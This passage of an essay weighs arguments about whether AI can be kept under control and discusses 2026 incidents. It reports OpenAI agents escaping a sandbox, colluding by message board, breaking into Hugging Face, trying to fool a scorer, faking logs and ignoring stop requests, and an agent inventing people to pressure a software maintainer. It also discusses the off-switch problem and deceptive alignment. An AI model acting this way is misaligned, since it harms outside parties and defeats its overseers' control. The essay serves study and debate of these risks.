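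Calling AI "designed" also overstates how much engineers decide. Training keeps whichever adjustments to a model's numbers score well, which is a kind of selection. Three biologists and AI scholars recently warned in the journal PNAS that AI could therefore evolve in dangerous directions. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees, saying in *What Does AI Want?* that it wants "nothing much".

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich argue that selection makes creatures selfish when nobody directs it, as in the wild. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and AI companies likewise keep the helpful models and discard the rest. Boudry and Friederich allow one exception, for AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision. Selection could then favour selfish systems, and they agree that this would be very dangerous.

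The comparison with dogs is a good answer to the claim that competition between AI companies must produce ruthless machines. But breeders can select only for behavior they see. If a breeder keeps the dogs that never steal food while he is in the room, he may end up with dogs that steal when he leaves.

### "AI is easy to control"

The machine-learning researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a more technical case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%, a figure the safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

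Pope and Belrose compare training a model with bringing up a child. Parents can't see inside a child's head and can reward or punish only what they notice, while developers can read every number in a model, and training changes those numbers directly to make the behaviour they want more likely. Developers can also run identical copies of a model through the same situation a thousand times, changing one detail each time, and go back to an earlier version if they dislike the result. Most children grow up reasonably decent under much cruder methods, so Pope and Belrose argue that developers should be able to do at least as well.

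These are real advantages, and nobody has anything like them over an employee or a soldier. But a developer can read every number in a model without knowing what the model will do in a new situation. Researchers are working on ways to interpret the numbers, but models have been growing more capable in the meantime. Training also needs a human or automatic judge to decide which behaviour to reward. When the judge makes a mistake, training builds it into the model as efficiently as it does good behaviour.

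Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, also argues that today's training methods may work well on current language models but fail on later systems that developers train differently. Even if the technical problem had an easy solution, he would remain pessimistic because people might not use it.

### How an ordinary goal could lead to resistance

Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio argue that a system could come to resist people because of the goal people gave it. They don't claim that machines have instincts.

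People find it hard to put what they want into words. In one of Russell's favourite examples, King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Anyone who gives a powerful system a goal has the same difficulty, because nobody can list everything they would mind losing.

Developers usually reward a result they can measure instead of writing out the full goal. This causes trouble when a system can score well without achieving the goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an old experiment with a boat-racing game, in which an agent (an AI system that acts by itself) learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Bengio fears a more serious form, in which a capable system finds that its surest way to a high score is to take over whatever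 does the scoring and stop people from taking it back.

Whatever the goal is, a system will usually achieve more of it if it stays switched on and has more resources. Russell illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering a cup, and there is a chance *q* that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is

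1 − *q*

If the robot first disables the switch, its expected score is 1. A robot that simply maximises its score will therefore disable the switch whenever *q* is above zero, even if it has no fear of death.

In a 2019 online debate with Russell about this example, LeCun replied that an engineer would have to be very stupid to leave out a safeguard. His argument holds up to a point. If the robot loses *P* points for disabling the switch, it will leave the switch alone as long as *P* is greater than *q*. A penalty of two points would always be enough. But if the robot is going to deliver 10,000 cups, it could lose 10,000 points by being switched off at the start, and the penalty would have to be much larger. The engineer also has to define what counts as disabling the switch. Hiding the remote control probably does, but it is less clear whether talking the owner out of using it does. This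 is the Midas problem again, because the safeguard depends on how well the engineer words it.

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley have proposed a different safeguard, making the robot unsure what its owner wants. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that coffee is worth 10 points to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth minus 10. Fetching the coffee regardless has an expected value of 2 points. If the robot lets the owner switch it off when the coffee is unwanted, the expected value rises to 6, because the bad outcome no longer happens. The robot then has a reason to keep the switch working. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about what the owner wants, or if the owner is a poor judge. With these numbers, if the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, letting the owner decide is worth only 2 points, the same as fetching the coffee regardless.

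In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell complains that people who say we can "just switch them off" talk as if a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that. He also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a warning against confident denials, though experts have also predicted many things that never happened.

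Until recently, both sides had to argue mainly from examples like these. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

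Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI, without payment, investigating what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of its programs couldn't be broken into as instructed. An agent given one of these impossible tasks found a place where it could leave messages for others. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

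The agents had soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But from reading about the test, they concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got it and fail them for cheating. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

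Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They looked for motives in the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

| Motive that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' attempts in private data | 89 |
| Wider access or credentials for the group | 66 |
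| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did the counting, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. But the interest in the scorer also appears throughout the agents' messages.

Bengio's worry about systems that target their own scoring fits these events better than film plots do. The agents were pursuing a score, and many of them collected passwords and access without knowing what they would need them for, much as Russell's argument implies. They did not need a survival instinct to do this. The incident therefore weakens LeCun and Zador's inference from "no instinct to dominate" to "no danger of losing control".

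It is also evidence against a simple version of the safety argument. If every goal leads a system to protect itself, these agents should have tried to keep running. Instead, some ended their own runs so the others could learn something about the scorer. Many of those agents had concluded that they could no longer pass their own task, so they had little left to protect. Similarly, the robot in Russell's coffee example has no reason to stop people from switching it off if it has already failed. Self-protection seems to depend on the goal and the circumstances, so people who call it a nearly universal drive should be more careful.

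The agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to stop and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, but the investigators found only small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, though a future system might use the same tricks on people.

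### Leaky sandboxes and obedient machines

LeCun has not changed his mind. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him about the incidents that autumn. Constantin (2026), in *I think he’s completely deluded*, reports that LeCun attributes the incidents to leaky sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment where developers can run untrusted programs.

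He is right that the sandbox failed to contain the agents. They got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had connected to it, and OpenAI has since built stronger barriers. But those flaws don't explain why the agents were looking for a way out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt whether better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation also has a practical limit, because customers want agents that can read their email, browse the web and run their software, which a fully isolated agent can't do.

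Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Both remarks support the optimists' view that AI isn't hostile. Russell and Bengio could accept them too, since their argument doesn't depend on AI being hostile.

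Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as "obedience, not rebellion". It argues that a full agent can choose its own ends, and that the test is whether it can refuse a task because of its own values. On this view, OpenAI's agents only served a goal that people had given them, so those people remain responsible.

The conclusion about responsibility is sensible, but "obedience" is the wrong word. The instructions told the agents to use only one specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and found no case of an agent concluding that the attack on Hugging Face was part of it. Employees who falsify their accounts to get a bonus may be serving a goal the company set, but few managers would call them obedient.

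A few agents also behaved as the essay says real agents do. OpenAI quotes some that saw the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Training may well explain these refusals, which would support Pope and Belrose's claim that developers can teach a model good values.

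But few agents refused. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% soon took part. One stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised, then carried on after another agent, which had no right to do so, gave it permission. The agents didn't try to alert any human.

### A second incident, with the internet switched on

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that did something similar without escaping from anything. In July 2026, the institute was testing seven models on a hacking exercise. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

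Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but he refused.

The counts imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs. The percentages are not very informative, because most of the actions belonged to one connected series, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But the incident is hard to blame on an insecure sandbox, since AISI says no agent tried to break out of one.

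AISI accepts some of the blame. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means. Testers also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because they assumed training made that instruction unnecessary. Impossible tasks don't explain all of the behaviour, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly and still targeted outsiders. AISI also can't say for certain when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

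### Safeguards that work when somebody turns them on

OpenAI's customers use its models with extra protections, including standing instructions, filters and a second system that reviews risky actions. None of these applied during the ExploitGym runs. In OpenAI's later tests on the same kind of task, the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make attempts to break into other systems more than 100 times rarer. The company also had software that checks chains of thought for bad behaviour, but it wasn't monitoring the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

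These figures are the best recent evidence for "AI is easy to control". They come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the problem can be solved, and the estimate for the monitoring software may overstate how well it works because OpenAI knew by then what to look for. Even if both figures are accurate, they also support Byrnes's objection, because OpenAI had the tools and didn't use them.

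A hundredfold reduction can also leave too much risk when there are very many agents. If 1% of 20,000 agents would break into outside systems given the chance, the reduction would cut their number from 200 to two. Even two could be too many, since a single agent started the main message board.

Pope and Belrose are right that training is a powerful way to shape a model, but OpenAI's findings show that it can also shape a model badly. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often, and training rewarded them for it. Nobody acted on the signs in time. OpenAI is now using training to reward agents that notice an impossible task and stop.

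Some evidence suggests that such corrections can work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research, mitigated all ten failures it had chosen as targets. If AI can do alignment research well, safety work could speed up along with everything else, which would answer one of the main arguments for pacing. But Anthropic ran the study itself, and mitigating a failure is not the same as eliminating it. Somebody also has to notice a failure before it can become a target, and before May 2026 nobody had listed agents setting up a message board as a possible failure.

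Developers have generally rated the danger from their own models as low. In 2025 Anthropic judged that there was a very low, though not negligible, risk that one of its models would help cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. METR reviewed that assessment and agreed with the overall rating but disputed some of the reasoning. Such ratings have been right about catastrophes so far, since none has happened, but they have been less reliable about smaller failures. OpenAI and AISI both describe behaviour that their own safeguards were not designed to handle.

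Optimists can also point out that people contained both incidents. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of discovering the problem, and its investigators found no resulting harm. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and had locked them out by 13 July.

OpenAI was slower. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. After the attack on Hugging Face subsided, agents spent another six days working their way into OpenAI's systems, and they gained full control of a research cluster before an alert on 19 July led staff to them. Luck may have helped at Hugging Face too. Wijk and colleagues report that many agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs,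 not because anyone had noticed them.

OpenAI then paused some of its training and spent weeks on alignment and security. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Late that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. One of the richest AI companies still hadn't fixed a fault it had made a priority two months earlier, though an optimist could fairly say that the tests found the fault and the company acted on it, as a carmaker would.

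### From these agents to more capable ones

The incidents may make AI look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Testers had removed safeguards, asked the AI to hack and sometimes set it impossible tasks. An office worker who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet does none of these things, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

They may also make future AI look safer than it will be. Investigators could reconstruct what happened because the agents wrote down their plans in readable form, which monitoring software also depends on. If a later model reasoned in a way that people couldn't read, or behaved well whenever it detected a test, its developers might see a clean record and have no way of knowing whether to trust it.

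Greater capability could make behaviour better or worse. A more capable model would face fewer impossible tasks and might have detected that no scorer was checking, but it might also have got further into Hugging Face before anyone noticed.

More testing helps only so much. If a system goes through *n* independent runs without a disaster, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible chance of disaster per run, with 95% confidence, at about

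3/*n*

For AISI's 122 runs, that is 2.5%. To show that the chance was below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean runs. Even then, the result would apply only to the same models under the same conditions, so a company that trains a new model or gives an old one new powers would have to start again. The rule also assumes that runs don't affect one another, but the agents in both incidents did.

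METR had earlier listed what a full inquiry into an incident should establish. According to The Decoder, the list includes whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. The inquiry that METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI covered neither question. The investigators couldn't have tested the first one directly anyway, because they had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack.

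## Can problems be fixed after they appear?

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Techno-optimists expect AI to become safe mostly in this way, as engineers fix faults found in use. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants governments to take a similar approach, called permissionless innovation. Anyone may build and release a new technology without asking first, and the law deals with harm after it happens. Under the rival rule, the precautionary principle, officials act against a possible harm before they are certain of it. Its strict form requires makers to show that a product is safe before they sell it.

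### Two rules and their exceptions

Thierer, in *Permissionless Innovation*, predicts that a country that puts precaution first will get fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that shares much of his worry, quotes his complaint about policy "guided at every turn by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios". The libertarian magazine Reason cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who described precaution as "trial without error" and argued that people who are not allowed to try new things keep living with old hazards. The magazine argues that precaution about AI would delay or prevent advances such as medicines, self-driving cars and safer materials.

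Defenders of precaution think their critics caricature them. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarises a white paper in which Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object that some policymakers treat any precaution about technology as luddism. Precaution can mean a test or a temporary limit, but rarely means a ban.

In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer also allows for some form of precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Human extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but nobody can show that AI makes it highly probable or immediate, so his exception doesn't cover it. His test seems too strict for a harm of this size. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, even though a crash would not be highly probable. Strict precaution has the opposite fault, because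 nobody can prove that a general-purpose system is safe in every use before anyone has used it. Both rules need to specify how much evidence is enough when the possible harm is permanent.

### False alarms and real ones

Optimists can point to many past restrictions that now look foolish. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor collect several in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress later passed a much narrower version. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption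 program. Courts and later administrations undid most of these encryption measures, and the technology the government had feared now makes people safer by protecting online banking and shopping.

Countermeasures have also followed new threats. Computer worms, which spread through networks by themselves, caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded with faster repairs, better browsers and operating systems, and payments to people who reported flaws. Fuzzers, programs that feed other software unexpected input until it crashes, can find flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these transitions were painful and that earlier government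 action might have reduced the damage.

Some warnings about new technology were justified, and a list of false alarms leaves them out. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but drivers could still buy it in Algeria until 2021, so correcting a known harm took about a century. Precaution worked with the sedative thalidomide. Around 1960 an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it until its maker supplied better evidence. In other countries, where pregnant women were already taking it, about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations.

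A list of harms from past technologies could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. The record is therefore good evidence of how people handle damage they survive, but it offers very little evidence about whether a new technology could cause extinction.

### How flying became safe

Yann LeCun compares making AI safe to making jet engines safe. He told an audience in 2023 that people worry about human-level AI because they can't imagine how something that doesn't exist yet could be safe. His example was asking an engineer in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one (Fortune, 2023). In Time's *Yann LeCun*, he adds that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise and took decades of fine-tuning. An editor's note in the same interview points out that thousands of passengers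 died during those decades.

LeCun is right that engineers learn a great deal from building things. But the first turbojets ran on test benches, where an explosion could hurt only people nearby. Frank Whittle ran his in 1937, four years before it powered an aircraft. The nearest equivalent for AI is a sandbox, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, shows how people learn from accidents. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets, made changes that it hoped would cover every likely cause, and resumed service in March. About two weeks later a second Comet broke up. The two crashes killed 56 people. Engineers did not find the cause until after the second crash, when they repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank until it burst, which showed that the metal was failing from fatigue. Later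 designers were able to build on this result because investigators had wreckage to study, officials could ground the fleet, and passengers could take other aircraft in the meantime.

Certification also helped make aviation safer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor list early aviation, along with steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories, among the industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety. Customers couldn't judge safety, so a careful company bore a cost that its rivals avoided. Narayanan and Kapoor think these races ended when regulation made companies pay for poor safety. In the United States, aviation companies themselves lobbied for the 1926 law under which the government began to certify aircraft and license pilots. Certification didn't guarantee safety, since the Comet had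 passed it, but it let officials make every manufacturer apply what investigators had learned from one manufacturer's crash.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey by two researchers who take the dangers seriously, includes another version of the optimists' argument, that nobody wrote rules for aeroplanes before working out how they would fly. They reply that AI is already flying, because people use it every day. This answers anyone who says it is too early for rules, but it gives little guidance on rules for systems that don't exist yet, which was LeCun's point.

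### When trial and error works

Fixing problems after they appear is a good policy if each failure does limited damage, someone notices it, people can undo it or at least prevent a repeat, and they do so before the stakes grow much. Most software meets these conditions. For example, when a chatbot makes up a restaurant, the annoyed user complains and the company changes the model.

People often fail to notice a harm when they can't tell what caused it. After a car crash, investigators can usually find the faulty part. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue over which harms the recommendation systems cause, and neither companies nor regulators have corrected much. Some AI products will be more like cars and others more like social media. Open-weight models also can't be recalled, which limits how far their harms can be reversed.

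A little arithmetic shows why speed matters. Suppose the damage that a typical failure could do doubles every *d* months, and a repair takes *c* months. By the time the repair is ready, the possible damage has grown by a factor of

2^(*c*/*d*)

If the damage a failure could do doubles every four months, a similar failure could do 19% more damage by the end of a one-month repair and eight times as much by the end of a year-long one. Slower growth in capability and quicker repairs both reduce this increase, so an optimist who dislikes slowing AI development has a good reason to want rapid incident reports and engineers ready to act on them.

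Some people expect small failures to give enough warning. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, worries about catastrophic risks from AI, but he expects to see new ones coming. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he borrows a joke from Rodney Brooks, in which the world meets arrogant machines, then annoying ones and then grumpy ones long before it meets a truly hostile one. The agent incidents of 2026 fit Schneier's prediction quite well, since they were alarming but did little lasting harm.

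Small failures are useful warnings of a large one only if it resembles them. Safety researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during tests and early use and does harm only after it has gained enough power. Such a system would produce few small failures to learn from. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that nobody knows how quickly AI would progress from mild failures to severe ones.

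### A hundred releases

Suppose each release of a more capable model carries a chance *q* of a failure from which humanity could not recover. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* releases is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

| Chance of an irrecoverable failure at each release (*q*) | 10 releases | 100 releases | 500 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |

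A 1% risk would seem small to a company deciding about one product, but a hundred such decisions would more likely than not lead to a disaster. The table also shows that people could learn little from ten safe releases about which value of *q* was correct, because they would probably have seen no disaster with either.

The formula leaves out several things, most importantly that engineers learn between releases. If *q* starts at 1% and engineers cut it by 5% of its current value each time, the chance of surviving 100 releases is 82%, compared with 37% if *q* stays constant. Growing capability could instead raise *q*. If *q* starts at 0.1% and rises by 5% of its current value each time, the chance is about 7%, compared with 90% with a constant *q*. Over a long series, whether the risk rises or falls can matter more than its starting value. An optimist who expects safety work to outpace capability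 and a pessimist who expects the reverse could therefore agree about how dangerous today's models are.

Nobody has measured *q*, and for many models it may be zero. The risks may not be independent either, because models from the same company can share a fault. Some releases also make later ones safer, for example by finding flaws in software before attackers do.

### Why "normal technology" would leave time for repairs

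Narayanan and Kapoor think people will have time to correct AI because it will change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. By "normal" they mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

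They divide the path from laboratory to economy into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individual people and firms adopt the products, and the technology spreads through society as workplaces, habits and laws change. A sudden advance at the first stage doesn't remove the delays at the others. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until owners rebuilt their production lines around the motors. The program AlphaZero learned to beat everyone at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because their developers had to avoid crashes while the cars were learning.

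Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why buyers are wary. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant someone had already spotted the infection.

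Their figures on generative AI show the difference between trying a product and depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence for measuring use in hours than for how much people use AI now.

Slow diffusion is a persuasive reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts overnight, but it is less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out in their May 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. AI companies don't have to wait either, so a danger from recursive self-improvement could grow inside a few of them before other organisations had adopted the previous version.

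### Keeping capable systems from gaining power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they want people to stop capable systems from acquiring much power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They think this is more promising than making powerful systems behave well, which is what alignment researchers mostly try to do. They would borrow safeguards from ordinary engineering and computer security: regular audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a limit, and access to only the data and equipment a task needs. They would not require a human to approve every action, because they think this usually ends with somebody approving everything without reading it.

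Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paper-clip story with a smaller example. A robot sent to buy paper clips "as quickly as possible" might ignore traffic laws or steal the paper clips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, and would never let it make decisions on which lives depended. This describes how careful organisations buy technology, but it assumes that early tests show how a system will behave when it has more power. Deceptive alignment would make that assumption false. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to detect it.

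Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research could show the true risk to be zero. They think it resembles the risk from an asteroid that, early in 2025, astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unlike the chance of nuclear war, which depends on events that haven't happened yet, the asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to fund research into misalignment before they restrict anyone. But astronomers had seven years to study the asteroid, and looking at it couldn't make it more dangerous. Studying more capable AI generally requires somebody to build it, which could itself add to the danger.

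### Resilience instead of restrictions

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, their term for limiting who may hold a powerful technology through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for advertising or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive, with email fraud filters, browsers that block malicious websites and staff training. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which would also help against terrorists who never use AI.

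They argue that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. Nuclear inspectors can track enriched uranium, which is hard to make and replace, but the methods for building AI are widely known and training is getting cheaper. They estimate that restrictions delay rivals and open models by a few months, after which a world that relied on the barrier alone would be unprepared. If many businesses depended on the same few permitted models, one flaw could also expose them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Windows.

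On this view, many of the safety measures that researchers request count as resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, transparency from developers and public money for research on risks, which they call useful whatever AI turns out to be. They disagree with many safety researchers about open models and competition. Open models and competition spread defensive tools widely and prevent any company from becoming too powerful, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They argue that a compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work because the same policy can reduce one danger and increase the other.

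This combination puts them outside both camps. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, lists the "normal technology" group separately because its members reject both utopian and dystopian accounts. Unlike Marc Andreessen, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect markets to deliver the benefits by themselves. They want governments to train workers, improve the electricity grid and compensate people who lose out. They worry most about familiar harms such as inequality, discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on deepfakes or lost jobs. In an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and says he is glad people study them.

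### Is AI now moving too fast?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the economy slowly, but he doesn't accept the conclusion about safety. He argues that AI gains abilities even its developers didn't foresee, so governments may need extraordinary powers to keep dangerous products off the market. In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a better justification, the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals do with their products, or bypasses the legislature. They don't reject every such measure, and they describe export controls on chips as modest, but they ask supporters of stronger powers to say where they would stop.

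Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that resilience is hard to achieve in practice, because it needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. The US government is bad at all of these, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Their account of diffusion implies another difficulty, since organisations that adopt technology slowly will also adopt defences slowly. A school or a small hospital may take years to install protection against an attack that a new model makes possible within weeks. Restrictions that delay such attacks by a few months could then be valuable, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a delay can help if defenders use it.

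*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's 2026 reply, disputes that people can keep control without technical breakthroughs, though its author accepts some of the policies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a reason the critics may be right. Full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI, and every fault in how developers monitor and train it would matter more. In the arithmetic above, the stakes would double faster while repairs still took as long as before.

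Narayanan (2026) accepted a limit of this kind in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is a good reply about jobs, but it leaves open whether a laboratory could lose control of a system before the wider economy had begun to change. An August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index, reports that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The essay relies on two case studies, and agents that only speed up human researchers could still shorten the time available to fix problems.

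Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that their views have changed further since the agent incidents. They look for a middle ground between security specialists and AI safety researchers, most of whom saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They remain cautiously optimistic that control methods can keep pace, but they want legal liability and standards for how AI companies run themselves, so that companies have a reason to use the safeguards they already have.

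## Do safety rules serve the public, the largest companies or rival countries?

A person could accept every technical worry about AI, including that AI agents sometimes escape human control, and still have reason to oppose the rules that safety researchers want. Large companies might use the rules to shut out competitors. Control of AI might pass to a few executives and officials, or China might overtake the United States while American developers wait for permission.

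### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece critical of Dario Amodei, compares it to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market.

Marc Andreessen uses a model that the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983 to explain how safety rules could serve the largest companies. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited from the same bans, which removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected them from startups and open-source developers. He expects the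 bootleggers to get what they want, even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites Adam Thierer on how companies gain influence over AI regulation. Legislators worry about AI but lack expertise, so they turn to the companies they mean to regulate, which often end up writing the rules.

Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. But their growth alone doesn't prove regulatory capture. Some of it came from takeovers during the crisis, such as JPMorgan Chase's purchases of Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, and large banks lobbied against important parts of the act.

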